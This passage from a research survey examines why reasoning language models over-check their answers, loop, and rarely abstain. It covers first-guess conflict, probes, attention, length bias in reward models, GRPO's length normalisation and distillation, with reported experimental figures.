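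Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning leads models to ask clarifying questions. Tao and colleagues found that Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro asked the right question at 37.2% of the ambiguous points it reached at medium effort and 47.3% at high effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4-mini, which rarely asked for clarification on short, ambiguous questions at any setting above low. They suggest that the model used the extra tokens to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information. The tasks may explain the difference, because search results can show a model several candidates that fit the description, while a short question gives it less reason to doubt its first reading.

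## Why models return to the question after finding an answer

When Dang, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 how many Rs there are in "strawberry", it spelled out the word, counted three, and wrote "But I thought strawberry has two Rs". It then spelled the word again several times, tried pronouncing it, and wrote as if it were checking a dictionary. Every complete count came to three. It still wrote "But I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs" before answering 3.

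In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain such traces as a conflict between two answers. In this example, the model first guesses 2 from the question alone, but its reasoning then produces 3. The conflict makes the model more likely to check again, and looking back at the question brings back the guess.

Models often change direction after they have found an answer. *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that the word "alternatively" was more frequent after the answer first appeared than before it in 80% of traces on MATH problems, but in only 19% of traces on a set of coding problems.

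### Measuring the first guess

Reasoning models don't normally write down a guess before they reason, so Dang and colleagues forced them to. They started the trace with a sentence such as "I will answer directly", closed the trace immediately, and let the model complete "The answer is:". This direct answer varies with the inserted sentence and with chance, so they used four sentences and drew 16 answers with each, for a total of 64 per question. They discarded numerical answers that differed from the most common one by orders of magnitude.

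The deviation score measures how far these guesses are from the answer the model gives after reasoning. For numerical questions it is the average distance between the n direct answers aᵢ and the final answer a:

D = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − a|

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the share of direct answers that differ from the final one. Suppose 48 of the 64 direct answers for "strawberry" are 2, the other 16 are 3, and the final answer is 3. The score is 48/64, or 0.75. If all 64 were 3, it would be zero.

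A forced answer might not correspond to anything that happens in normal reasoning. To check, Dang and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. The probe predicted the most common direct answer for 85% of 200 test words using only the states for the question. So the network has already computed something close to that answer by the time it finishes reading the question.

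### Longer traces when the guess and the result differ

For letter counting, Dang and colleagues chose 10,000 words that each contain the target letter at least three times and have at least one double letter. A model reads several letters as one token, so it can easily miscount double letters unless it spells the word out. The researchers also used KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, and competition problems from the AIME.

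For each task, the table compares the lengths of responses to the half of the questions with lower deviation scores and the half with higher scores. The letter-counting rows are for questions asked in Chinese.

| Task | Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy of direct answers | Tokens, lower half → upper half | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter counting | DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 55.8% | 557 → 736 | 32% |
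| Letter counting | QwQ-32B | 92.6% | 36.8% | 716 → 866 | 21% |
| Letter counting | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.3% | 17.3% | 944 → 1,229 | 30% |
| KnowLogic | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 29.4% | 2,966 → 4,214 | 42% |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.7% | 3.3% | 7,935 → 9,764 | 23% |

When the researchers asked the letter-counting questions in English, the increase was smaller, between 15% and 21%.

Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. Dang and colleagues reply that the models took about equally long to reach their first answer regardless of the deviation score, so the extra text came after that answer. This holds well for letter counting, but on KnowLogic, R1 reached its first answer sooner on the questions with the lowest scores, which suggests that those questions were somewhat easier.

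The AIME evidence is much weaker. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, with one trace for each, and lengths within each half typically vary by about 6,000 tokens. R1's increase of about 1,800 tokens is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The score is also less meaningful when nearly every guess is wrong. A guess of 20 misses a correct answer of 211 by 191 and a correct answer of 900 by 880, but there is no clear reason why the second miss should cause more doubt.

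Even in letter counting, wrong guesses explain only part of the length of the reasoning. R1 still wrote 557 tokens per word for the half of the words where its guesses were closer to its results. Wrong guesses also can't easily explain why QwQ produced 13 solutions to 2 + 3, since its direct answer was almost certainly 5. Dang and colleagues accept that models do some checking even when the guess and the result agree.

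### Deleting the question and changing the guess

To test for causes, Dang and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. In one experiment they deleted the question from the model's context as soon as the trace contained an answer, and let the model continue from its own reasoning alone. They measured the share of the remaining text that disappeared:

r = (L_original − L_deleted) / (L_original − P_first)

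In letter counting, the answer first appeared after 245 tokens, and the output continued for another 837, ending at 1,082. With the question deleted, the output ended at 782 tokens. That is 300 fewer, or 36% of the 837 tokens that had followed the answer.

The reduction ranged from 31% to 53% across five sets of questions. Accuracy on letter counting fell by about half a point. On AIME 2025, the model answered 14 of 30 questions correctly, up from 11, mostly because it got stuck repeating itself less often.

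The result shows that access to the question prolongs reasoning, but not that the guess is responsible, because deleting the question also stops the model from checking other things against it, such as whether it copied a number correctly. Deleting an equally long piece of other text would have been a useful comparison. About half to two thirds of the later reasoning remained after the deletion, so a large part of the rechecking doesn't require the question.

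The other experiment changed the model's guess but not the question. Dang and colleagues trained the model on false statements about the letter counts of the 500 words with the lowest deviation scores, with 50 rephrasings for each word. For the 500 words with the highest scores, they trained it on true statements, such as that "strawberry" has three Rs. They also trained more copies of the model on statements about other words, to account for the effect of the training itself.

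| Words tested | Statements in training | Tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good guesses before | False, about other words | 356 | 89.5% |
| Good guesses before | False, about these words | 455 | 83.4% |
| Bad guesses before | True, about other words | 601 | 67.0% |
| Bad guesses before | True, about these words | 412 | 76.6% |

False guesses lengthened the output by 28% and correct ones shortened it by 31%. Both differences are more than four standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence for the theory. The spread in length also tripled with false guesses, so some traces probably became much longer while others hardly changed.

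Training a model to state that a word has two Rs might change how it spells or counts the word, as well as its first guess. Either change could explain the drop in accuracy.

### What the model attends to when it writes "Wait"

For each new token, a language model gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. In a "strawberry" trace, Dang and colleagues compared the weights when the model wrote "three" as its count with the weights when it then wrote "Wait". At "Wait", attention shifted from the letter-by-letter count that had produced this answer towards the question, the model's paraphrase of it, and its early doubts about the spelling.

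They then checked this in many letter-counting traces. They divided each attention weight from the token at position p by 1/p, the weight every earlier token would get if attention were spread evenly. By this measure, attention to the question was more than four times as high at words such as "wait" as elsewhere. Attention to intermediate results also rose, but less.

The paper is inconsistent about where in the network this happens. The main figures cover layers 21 to 30 of 48, and their caption reports the same trend in other layers, but an appendix reports no marked rise there. Attention weights don't establish a cause, but they are consistent with the deletion experiment, since a deleted question can't receive attention.

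Dang and colleagues took 100 words for which the model's usual guess was 2 and its final answer was correctly 3, and made the model answer after each sentence of its trace. On average, the guess had no measurable effect on the answer once the model had spelled out the word. The effect faded gradually only in a subset that the researchers selected for strong bias. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the guess causes the later doubts, because the guess would have to prompt more checking in many traces where it no longer changes what the model would answer.

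A probe gives some support for that, as it predicted the guess with over 72% accuracy from hidden states just before words like "wait". But when a model is about to write "But I thought strawberry has two Rs", its hidden state may already contain the "two" because that is the next number it will mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, show how strong this effect can be in a synthetic puzzle. They probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate. The probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, where guessing would give 18.6%.

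### Why shorter traces keep the same pattern

Several methods shorten reasoning traces without changing the first guess, and Dang and colleagues tested whether the guess still affected the reasoning that remained. Two versions of Chen and colleagues' method train the model on traces cut soon after the first correct solution, one by imitating the short traces and the other by preference tuning that favours them over the long ones. SEAL changes the hidden states while the model is writing. The stopping probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ends the trace when it predicts that the current answer is correct.

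The table gives the results for letter counting, again divided by deviation score.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, lower half → upper half | Difference | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.4% | 935 → 1,229 | 294 | 31% |
| Imitating short traces | 78.9% | 451 → 572 | 121 | 27% |
| Preferring short traces | 76.7% | 555 → 813 | 258 | 46% |
| SEAL | 77.4% | 581 → 805 | 224 | 39% |
| Stopping probe | 73.1% | 703 → 913 | 210 | 30% |
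| Deleting the question | 72.9% | 727 → 838 | 111 | 15% |
| Stopping on high attention to the question | 72.9% | 472 → 517 | 45 | 9% |

Dang and colleagues conclude from the percentages that existing methods leave the influence of the guess in place, which is true in relative terms. But every method also reduced the difference in tokens, which matters more to someone who pays by the token. Imitating short traces reduced it by more than half, almost as much as deleting the question did.

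The relative effect probably survives because these methods make the model check less in general but leave the wrong guess in its weights and the question in its context. Imitating short traces lowered accuracy on harder problems, from 63.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2024.

The last method in the table is the researchers' own. It ends the trace if the model's attention to the question is unusually high when it finishes a sentence. They describe the method as preliminary, because it depends on choosing the right layer and threshold, and they tested it only on letter counting.

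### From a wrong guess to unclear wording

All of these questions have definite answers, either a number or a set of options, and none of the experiments tested ambiguous wording. The two causal experiments also used the same 14-billion-parameter model. Applying the theory to unclear questions is therefore an inference, and it works better for some kinds than for others.

The theory fits ambiguous questions best. A model might guess 7 for "What is half of 6 plus 4?", then get 5 from a different reading and go back to the question to find out why the answers differ. It would then be rechecking the wording rather than the arithmetic. For "Waht is 7 pluss 5", the guess and the result should both be 12, so the theory predicts little extra checking. For a missing-premise question, it makes no definite prediction, because the deviation score needs a final answer and a good response doesn't contain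 one. The early suspicion that a fact is missing is also a different kind of conflict from a disagreement between two answers.

Testing the prediction about ambiguity would take little compute. One could sample 64 direct answers to each of several hundred ambiguous questions and check whether reasoning traces are longer when the direct answers are split between the readings. Deleting only the ambiguous phrase after the first answer would then show whether access to the wording matters.

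In related work, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on questions about what other people believe, and reports that ambiguity leads to a scattered search and to self-corrections that make answers worse. *Value Leakage* (2026), which tests newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7, reports that most of them reasoned for longer when their first estimate of a quantity fell on the "bad" side of a threshold. This looks like another case of a result conflicting with what the model was inclined to answer, but it is only a correlation.

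### Signals of correctness that models do not use

A model that could tell when its answer was right would have less reason to keep checking. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that models' hidden states contain at least some information about whether an answer is right. They cut traces into passages that each contain an intermediate answer, had another model mark the answers as right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict the mark from the hidden state at the end of the passage. On the kind of problem it was trained on, the probe ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one at least 70% of the time in nearly all cases, and over 90% of the time for the best model on AIME problems.

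Before an 8-billion-parameter model gave its answer, a probe could predict with some accuracy whether that answer would be right. The probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a passage, compared with 79% at its best.

On MATH problems, the researchers then stopped this model at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct. This saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to five percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

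Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use that information. The failure is harder to establish, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers and the rest of the network may be unable to read the same pattern. The pattern also depends on the subject. A probe trained on grade-school mathematics was little better than chance on logic questions, and probes trained on easier mathematics gave badly calibrated probabilities on AIME problems.

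The evidence from larger models is similar. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from partial traces. On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer from near the start, long before another language model could find a conclusion in the text. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens. On harder science questions, the answer emerged gradually, and stopping early saved up to 30%.

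Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed a lot. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' finding that models check less when the guess matches the result. However, the backtracking did not consistently happen at the same point as the change, so a "Wait" is better evidence that the model was uncertain about the question than that it had just changed its answer.

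Han and colleagues' warning about upcoming words also applies to these probes, though probably less strongly. When they tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, using multiple-choice questions like Boppana and colleagues', the final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next option the model would mention. They changed the model, task and type of probe at once, so they can't say why the results differ.

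### Turning reflection up and down

Researchers can also change how much a model rechecks by editing its hidden states. SEAL sorts the paragraphs of a trace into execution (carrying out a step), reflection and transition (switching approach). It averages the hidden states at the start of each kind, giving H_E, H_R and H_T, and calculates a direction:

S = H_E − (H_R + H_T)

Adding the direction S at each paragraph break pushes the model towards carrying out steps. In Dang and colleagues' test, this shortened the average letter-counting response from 1,082 tokens to 693 and raised accuracy by four points, so S has a causal effect on length. Since the relative effect of the guess didn't shrink, S seems to control how much the model rechecks overall rather than what triggers the rechecking.

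According to studies surveyed by Hu and colleagues, models already have directions for backtracking before any reasoning training, and the training mostly teaches them when to use those directions. One of these studies found that steering works only after the model has finished setting up the problem, and that steering too strongly can bring back the original behaviour. The first limit could matter for unclear questions, because much of the deliberation over wording happens while the model is still working out what the problem is.

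When a model is trained on a single task, its ability to check answers can depend on very few parts of the network. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used R1's method to train a model on a number puzzle called CountDown. Switching off as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its answers. They found similar components in a general R1 model, but a model that does many tasks may well have other ways to check.

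### Repetition that feeds itself

In some traces, the model never stops checking its answer. In Dang and colleagues' letter-counting test, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got stuck repeating the same text in 6.6% of high-deviation cases and 2.8% of low-deviation cases. A wrong guess may start the repetition, but other work suggests that it then sustains itself.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions, truth-teller puzzles and logical paradoxes. They distinguished loops of digits, which occur in all kinds of models, from loops of statements, which occur mostly in reasoning models. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell into loops of statements on 37% of the problems, while the conventional Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct never did. Commercial models had much lower rates, such as 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning.

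A reasoning trace starts to repeat its meaning before it repeats its words. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their hidden states and found that a trace begins to cycle through the same few groups while its sentences still differ. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually frequent at this stage and receive more attention. Once the wording repeats too, the recent text consists mostly of copies. The model gives recent text a lot of attention, so each copy makes the next one more likely.

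In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) explain how a loop can start without any wrong guess. Suppose a student model learns from a teacher that restates a known fact with probability p and otherwise takes the correct next step. If the student can't tell the correct step from n − 1 plausible alternatives, it gives each of the n steps a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, restating has a probability of 0.3 and each step has 0.14. A student that always picks the most likely option will restate the fact every time, even though its teacher moved forward 70% of the time.

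Real models behave as this predicts. When always choosing the most likely token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. The student also looped more often on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%). Sampling tokens more randomly removed most of the loops, but the student's responses were still longer than the teacher's.

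This may explain missing-premise questions better than the theory of first guesses does. When a fact is missing, the model has no correct next step to find, but it can always easily reread the question. Pipis and colleagues did not test such questions, so this too is an inference. The explanation also strengthens the concern about Fan and colleagues' experiments, in which the open models always chose the most likely token.

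Most deliberation over wording resembles the stage before a loop, in which the meaning repeats but the words still vary. It isn't strictly a loop, because the model eventually stops and answers. R1 did this when it kept returning to "half that much" in the robe problem. Duan and colleagues built a detector for this stage, and it usually gave a warning more than 1,000 tokens before a loop. It also gave one in about 30% of traces that never looped, so a model can repeat the same few ideas for a while without going on to loop.

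## What training rewards, and how far that explains the behaviour

Verbosity from instruction tuning is a poor explanation for overthinking, because long reasoning traces come mostly from a different stage of training with a different reward. It does explain some long answers. Developers usually follow instruction tuning with preference tuning, which trains a model towards responses that people rate higher, and people tend to rate longer responses higher.

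### Length bias in preference tuning

In its classic form, preference tuning has two steps. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. If two responses have scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A response that scores one point higher than another should be preferred 73% of the time. In the second step, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

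Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did this with Llama-7B and three sets of comparisons.

| Comparisons | Longer response preferred | Correlation between score and length | Tokens before → after tuning | Gain in score not due to length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to general questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Answers to technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
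| Conversations | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column compares responses of similar length before and after tuning. On general questions, almost all of the improvement in score came from longer responses. People comparing these answers preferred the longer one only 56% of the time, but the reward model's scores still correlated closely with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most of the comparisons, and that the models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

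The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only on how close they came to a target length. On general questions, the model trained this way beat the untuned one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the real reward model. On conversations it won 64%, against 63%. These figures come from simulated judges, which may favour long answers. Length also can't be the only thing that training changed, because picking the longest of eight untuned answers to each general question gave longer text than training on the formula did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons.

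The bias was still present in reward models two years later. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests them on pairs such as a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise and a version about four times as long that adds little. It reports that the models favour the verbose versions too much, and that retraining largely corrects this.

Some developers have since overcorrected for length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school problems, comparing a wrong answer with a concise correct answer of similar length and with a padded correct one. The oldest model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often, so they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Length bias in preference tuning can now favour either longer or shorter answers, which makes it a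 weaker explanation for overthinking in recent models.

All five reward models shared a bias against expressions of doubt, which may matter more for unclear questions. They gave a wrong answer a lower score when Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to it. Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A language model tuned with such scores could learn to sound certain, although doubting one's own answer is different from pointing out that the question lacks a fact.

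### Free tokens and questions that always have answers

Reasoning traces grow mainly during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. In a guide to how developers train models to reason more or less, Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, writes the reward for DeepSeek-R1 as:

R_total = R_accuracy + R_format

Neither term depends on length, so extra tokens don't reduce the reward as long as the response fits within the output limit. Suppose another 1,000 tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 99.0% to 99.1%. The expected reward rises by 0.001, so the check is worthwhile. If each token carried a penalty of 0.00001, the penalty for the check would be 0.01, ten times the gain.

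The reward doesn't penalise length, so it favours neither of two correct responses that differ only in length. This helps explain why training doesn't remove useless checking, but it is a weaker explanation of why training would add any. The reward can favour checking only if checking raises accuracy on at least some questions.

Developers also train models on questions that have answers, because a program can only check a response by comparing it with a correct answer. On those questions, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess with a 2% chance of being right scores 0.02 on average.

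### Why long wrong answers get a smaller penalty

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of G responses, and the program gives each response oᵢ a reward Rᵢ. GRPO converts this into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training then maximises the following, averaged over questions:

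J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

|oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated model gives to token t of that response, divided by the probability given by the model that wrote the response. The clip function limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. Training makes the tokens of better-than-average responses more likely and those of worse-than-average responses less likely.

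In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the factor 1/|oᵢ|, which divides each response's advantage by its length in tokens. Suppose a model writes four responses, two correct and two wrong. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one. The table shows each token's share of the advantage, leaving out the factor 1/G.

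| Response | Advantage in GRPO | Per token in GRPO | Per token in Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.00005 |
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0001 | +0.00005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.00005 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0001 | −0.00005 |

GRPO penalises each token of the long wrong response a hundredth as much as each token of the short one. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers much more strongly than long ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones.

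The last column shows Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), the correction that Liu, Chen and colleagues propose. It divides by a constant, here 10,000, instead of by each response's length. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages here are +0.5 and −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It multiplies the advantages by 3 if one response in eight is correct, compared with 2 if half are correct.

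To test the correction, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer while the reward was rising. After the reward slowed, responses kept growing with GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same. So some of the growth probably helped the model solve problems, but GRPO's formula caused some of the rest.

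Liu, Chen and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. All five divided by response length, even though PPO's formula doesn't include this step.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested the effects of wrong and correct responses separately. It trained a model on the number puzzle Countdown, using only penalties in one run and only positive advantages in another. Responses grew longer early in training only in the run with penalties. That growth was strongest when the training divided by the standard deviation, so GRPO's other normalisation can also lengthen responses.

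Wrong answers can also become longer for other reasons. In a single run in *Residual Advantage* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while its wrong ones mostly averaged between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The reward in this run penalised length only for correct responses, and hard questions lead to both long responses and wrong ones.

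The length effect can't act directly on questions as easy as 7 + 5. If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question has no influence on training. If only a few are wrong, the push towards short correct answers competes with the push towards long wrong ones. Long traces on easy questions must therefore carry over from harder ones, where the models were often wrong or where more text helped.

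The difficulty of the training questions should then affect the length of responses, and *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) supports this for models that work with images. A harder training set produces more wrong responses, so training pushes the model more strongly towards long responses until it can solve most of the questions.

### Training runs in which responses became shorter

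Reinforcement learning can shorten responses as well as lengthen them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two models became shorter during training on coding problems. Many of their early responses were long and repetitive, and some reached the token limit before giving an answer, so shorter responses may have earned more reward. R1-Zero, by contrast, started as a base model that wrote much less. The direction of the change probably depends on whether a model starts out reasoning too little or too much.

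The effect of training on response length also depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO reduced responses to almost nothing in an experiment on questions about sound recordings. The model could apparently earn the reward without a reasoning trace, and it dropped the trace even though length was not penalised. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on moderately sized sets of mathematics problems often shortens responses at first, with no loss of accuracy.

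Researchers also disagree about how much the division by length matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and wrong responses usually balance out in GRPO, which makes the effect small. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues observed the effect in GRPO, but they used small models. The effect on R1, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, is unknown.

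### Whether later recipes removed the effect

Many later recipes changed the formula. DAPO adds up the terms for all tokens in a group and divides once by the group's total length, so that every token in the group counts equally. *Magistral* (2025) describes the same change in the training of Mistral's reasoning models. By November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, presented Dr. GRPO as a one-line fix for responses that get longer without becoming more accurate.

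*λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as partial remedies. With DAPO, for example, a token in a group of long responses still counts for less than a token in a group of short responses.

Correcting the formula doesn't prevent overthinking. Magistral Small, which Mistral trained without GRPO's lighter penalty for long wrong answers, wrote more than any other model on the simple questions in OptimalThinkingBench. The correction may still have helped, since Magistral Small differs from the other models in many other ways.

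Some developers have also started penalising long responses during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training that still uses GRPO but applies a different length penalty for each effort setting. Raschka reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a token budget for each problem. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response scores 1, a wrong one 0, and any response over the budget −1.

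Tokens are therefore no longer free in the training of several leading open models. But this budget does nothing to make abstaining worthwhile. On a question with a reference answer, "I don't know" earns 0, as does a short wrong guess, while a lucky guess earns 1. A model trained only on such tasks would learn to guess sooner rather than to ask for the missing fact. (Moonshot also trained K3 on other tasks with different rewards, which might encourage asking.)

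### What reasoning training does to abstention

To measure how reasoning training affects abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the reasoning models R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B with the conventional models they were trained from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct respectively. When the right response was to abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. They also did worse on mathematics and science, the subjects their training had concentrated on.

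The researchers' 4,000-token limit on each trace probably doesn't explain the drop, although it forced models to answer and could have interrupted some before they decided to abstain. When s1.1's limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics questions and less often on another.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a released copy from each stage of training. Abstention improved for most kinds of question during the first two stages, instruction tuning and a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model. It then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

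For questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply during instruction tuning, before models were rewarded for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such questions. If so, instruction tuning does contribute to the problem by teaching models to answer every request, which has little to do with verbosity.

The improvement on other questions may look larger than it was, because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources. This overlap could also explain why preference tuning seemed to help here even though Fein and colleagues' reward models penalised expressions of doubt.

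To test the role of the training questions directly, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, all answerable. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after it. Shi and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax.

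They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable. On those problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable word problems: ordinary training → 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on MATH-500: ordinary training → 10% unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% |
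| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% |

This is the best evidence that low abstention comes from training only on answerable questions, because the algorithm and most of the problems stayed the same. The smallest model learned to abstain when 30% of the problems were unanswerable, so it is less of an exception than it seems. The change also lowered accuracy somewhat elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, and accuracy on a set of 40 competition problems fell by up to ten points.

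The results also help explain why permission to abstain often fails. Shi and colleagues' models saw the instruction about "I don't know" with every training question, but ordinary training never rewarded that reply, so the models learned to ignore the instruction.

Two weaknesses limit the result. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, only 87% of the changes were correct, so training sometimes rewarded the models for giving up on problems they could have solved. The test also included no answerable factual questions for comparison. Two of the models said "I don't know" to at least 94% of the unanswerable ones, such as "where are all aliens located?", but they may have learned to say it whenever a question wasn't about mathematics.

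Shi and colleagues measured refusals and accuracy, not trace length, so their experiment can explain why a model still answers when it suspects a missing fact, but not why it writes thousands of tokens before answering.

### Fifty responses from R1

Many reasoning models never go through this kind of reinforcement learning, because their developers train them to imitate another model's reasoning traces, a method called distillation. Fan and colleagues suggest that overthinking begins in reinforcement learning that does too little to control response length, and then spreads to other models through distillation.

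To test the second part, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables and then gave it grade-school problems. Its responses became much longer for both complete and incomplete problems. They were also longer for incomplete problems than for complete ones, which had not been true before the training. The model abstained less often.

Surprisingly few examples were enough, but they were extreme. R1's responses to these formulas averaged 4,757 tokens, and it abstained on only 6% of them. Nearly all the examples therefore showed a long response that ended by answering an unanswerable question.

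The experiment didn't include a comparison in which Qwen was trained on 50 of R1's responses to complete questions, so it is unclear whether Qwen learned to deliberate when something is missing or picked up R1's general style, which made its responses longer. Either way, a model can pick up the habit from another model's responses without any reward for length. The habit may even become stronger in the second model, as Pipis and colleagues found when a student model looped more often than its teacher. The experiment doesn't test Fan and colleagues' explanation of how R1 acquired the habit.

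### Long answers and long traces

Ordinary instruction-tuned models have also been through preference tuning, and they respond briefly to missing facts. All five that Fan and colleagues tested wrote slightly less on grade-school problems when a fact was missing. One of the five, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, averaged 219 tokens on the incomplete problems and abstained on 44% of them. s1.1-32B, which was fine-tuned from that model, averaged 5,024 tokens and abstained on 16%. Both models had the same preference tuning, so the difference must come from s1.1-32B's later training on reasoning traces.

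Preference tuning isn't necessary for long traces either, since R1-Zero developed them without preference tuning or instruction tuning. None of these studies tested R1-Zero on missing-premise questions, so its example shows only that long reasoning in general can develop without such tuning.

Preference tuning explains a long final answer better than it explains a long trace. The reward models described above learned from responses with no separate trace, so they scored the text that a user would read. When a model repeats its working in the answer, as in the problem about red and green apples, length bias is a plausible cause. Counting all the tokens in a response combines the lengths of the answer and the trace, which can make preference tuning look responsible for both.

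Some rechecking was present before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, and it wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, though not always with better accuracy. The training seems to have made rechecking much more frequent, at first because longer reasoning solved more problems, and perhaps later because long wrong answers received smaller penalties.

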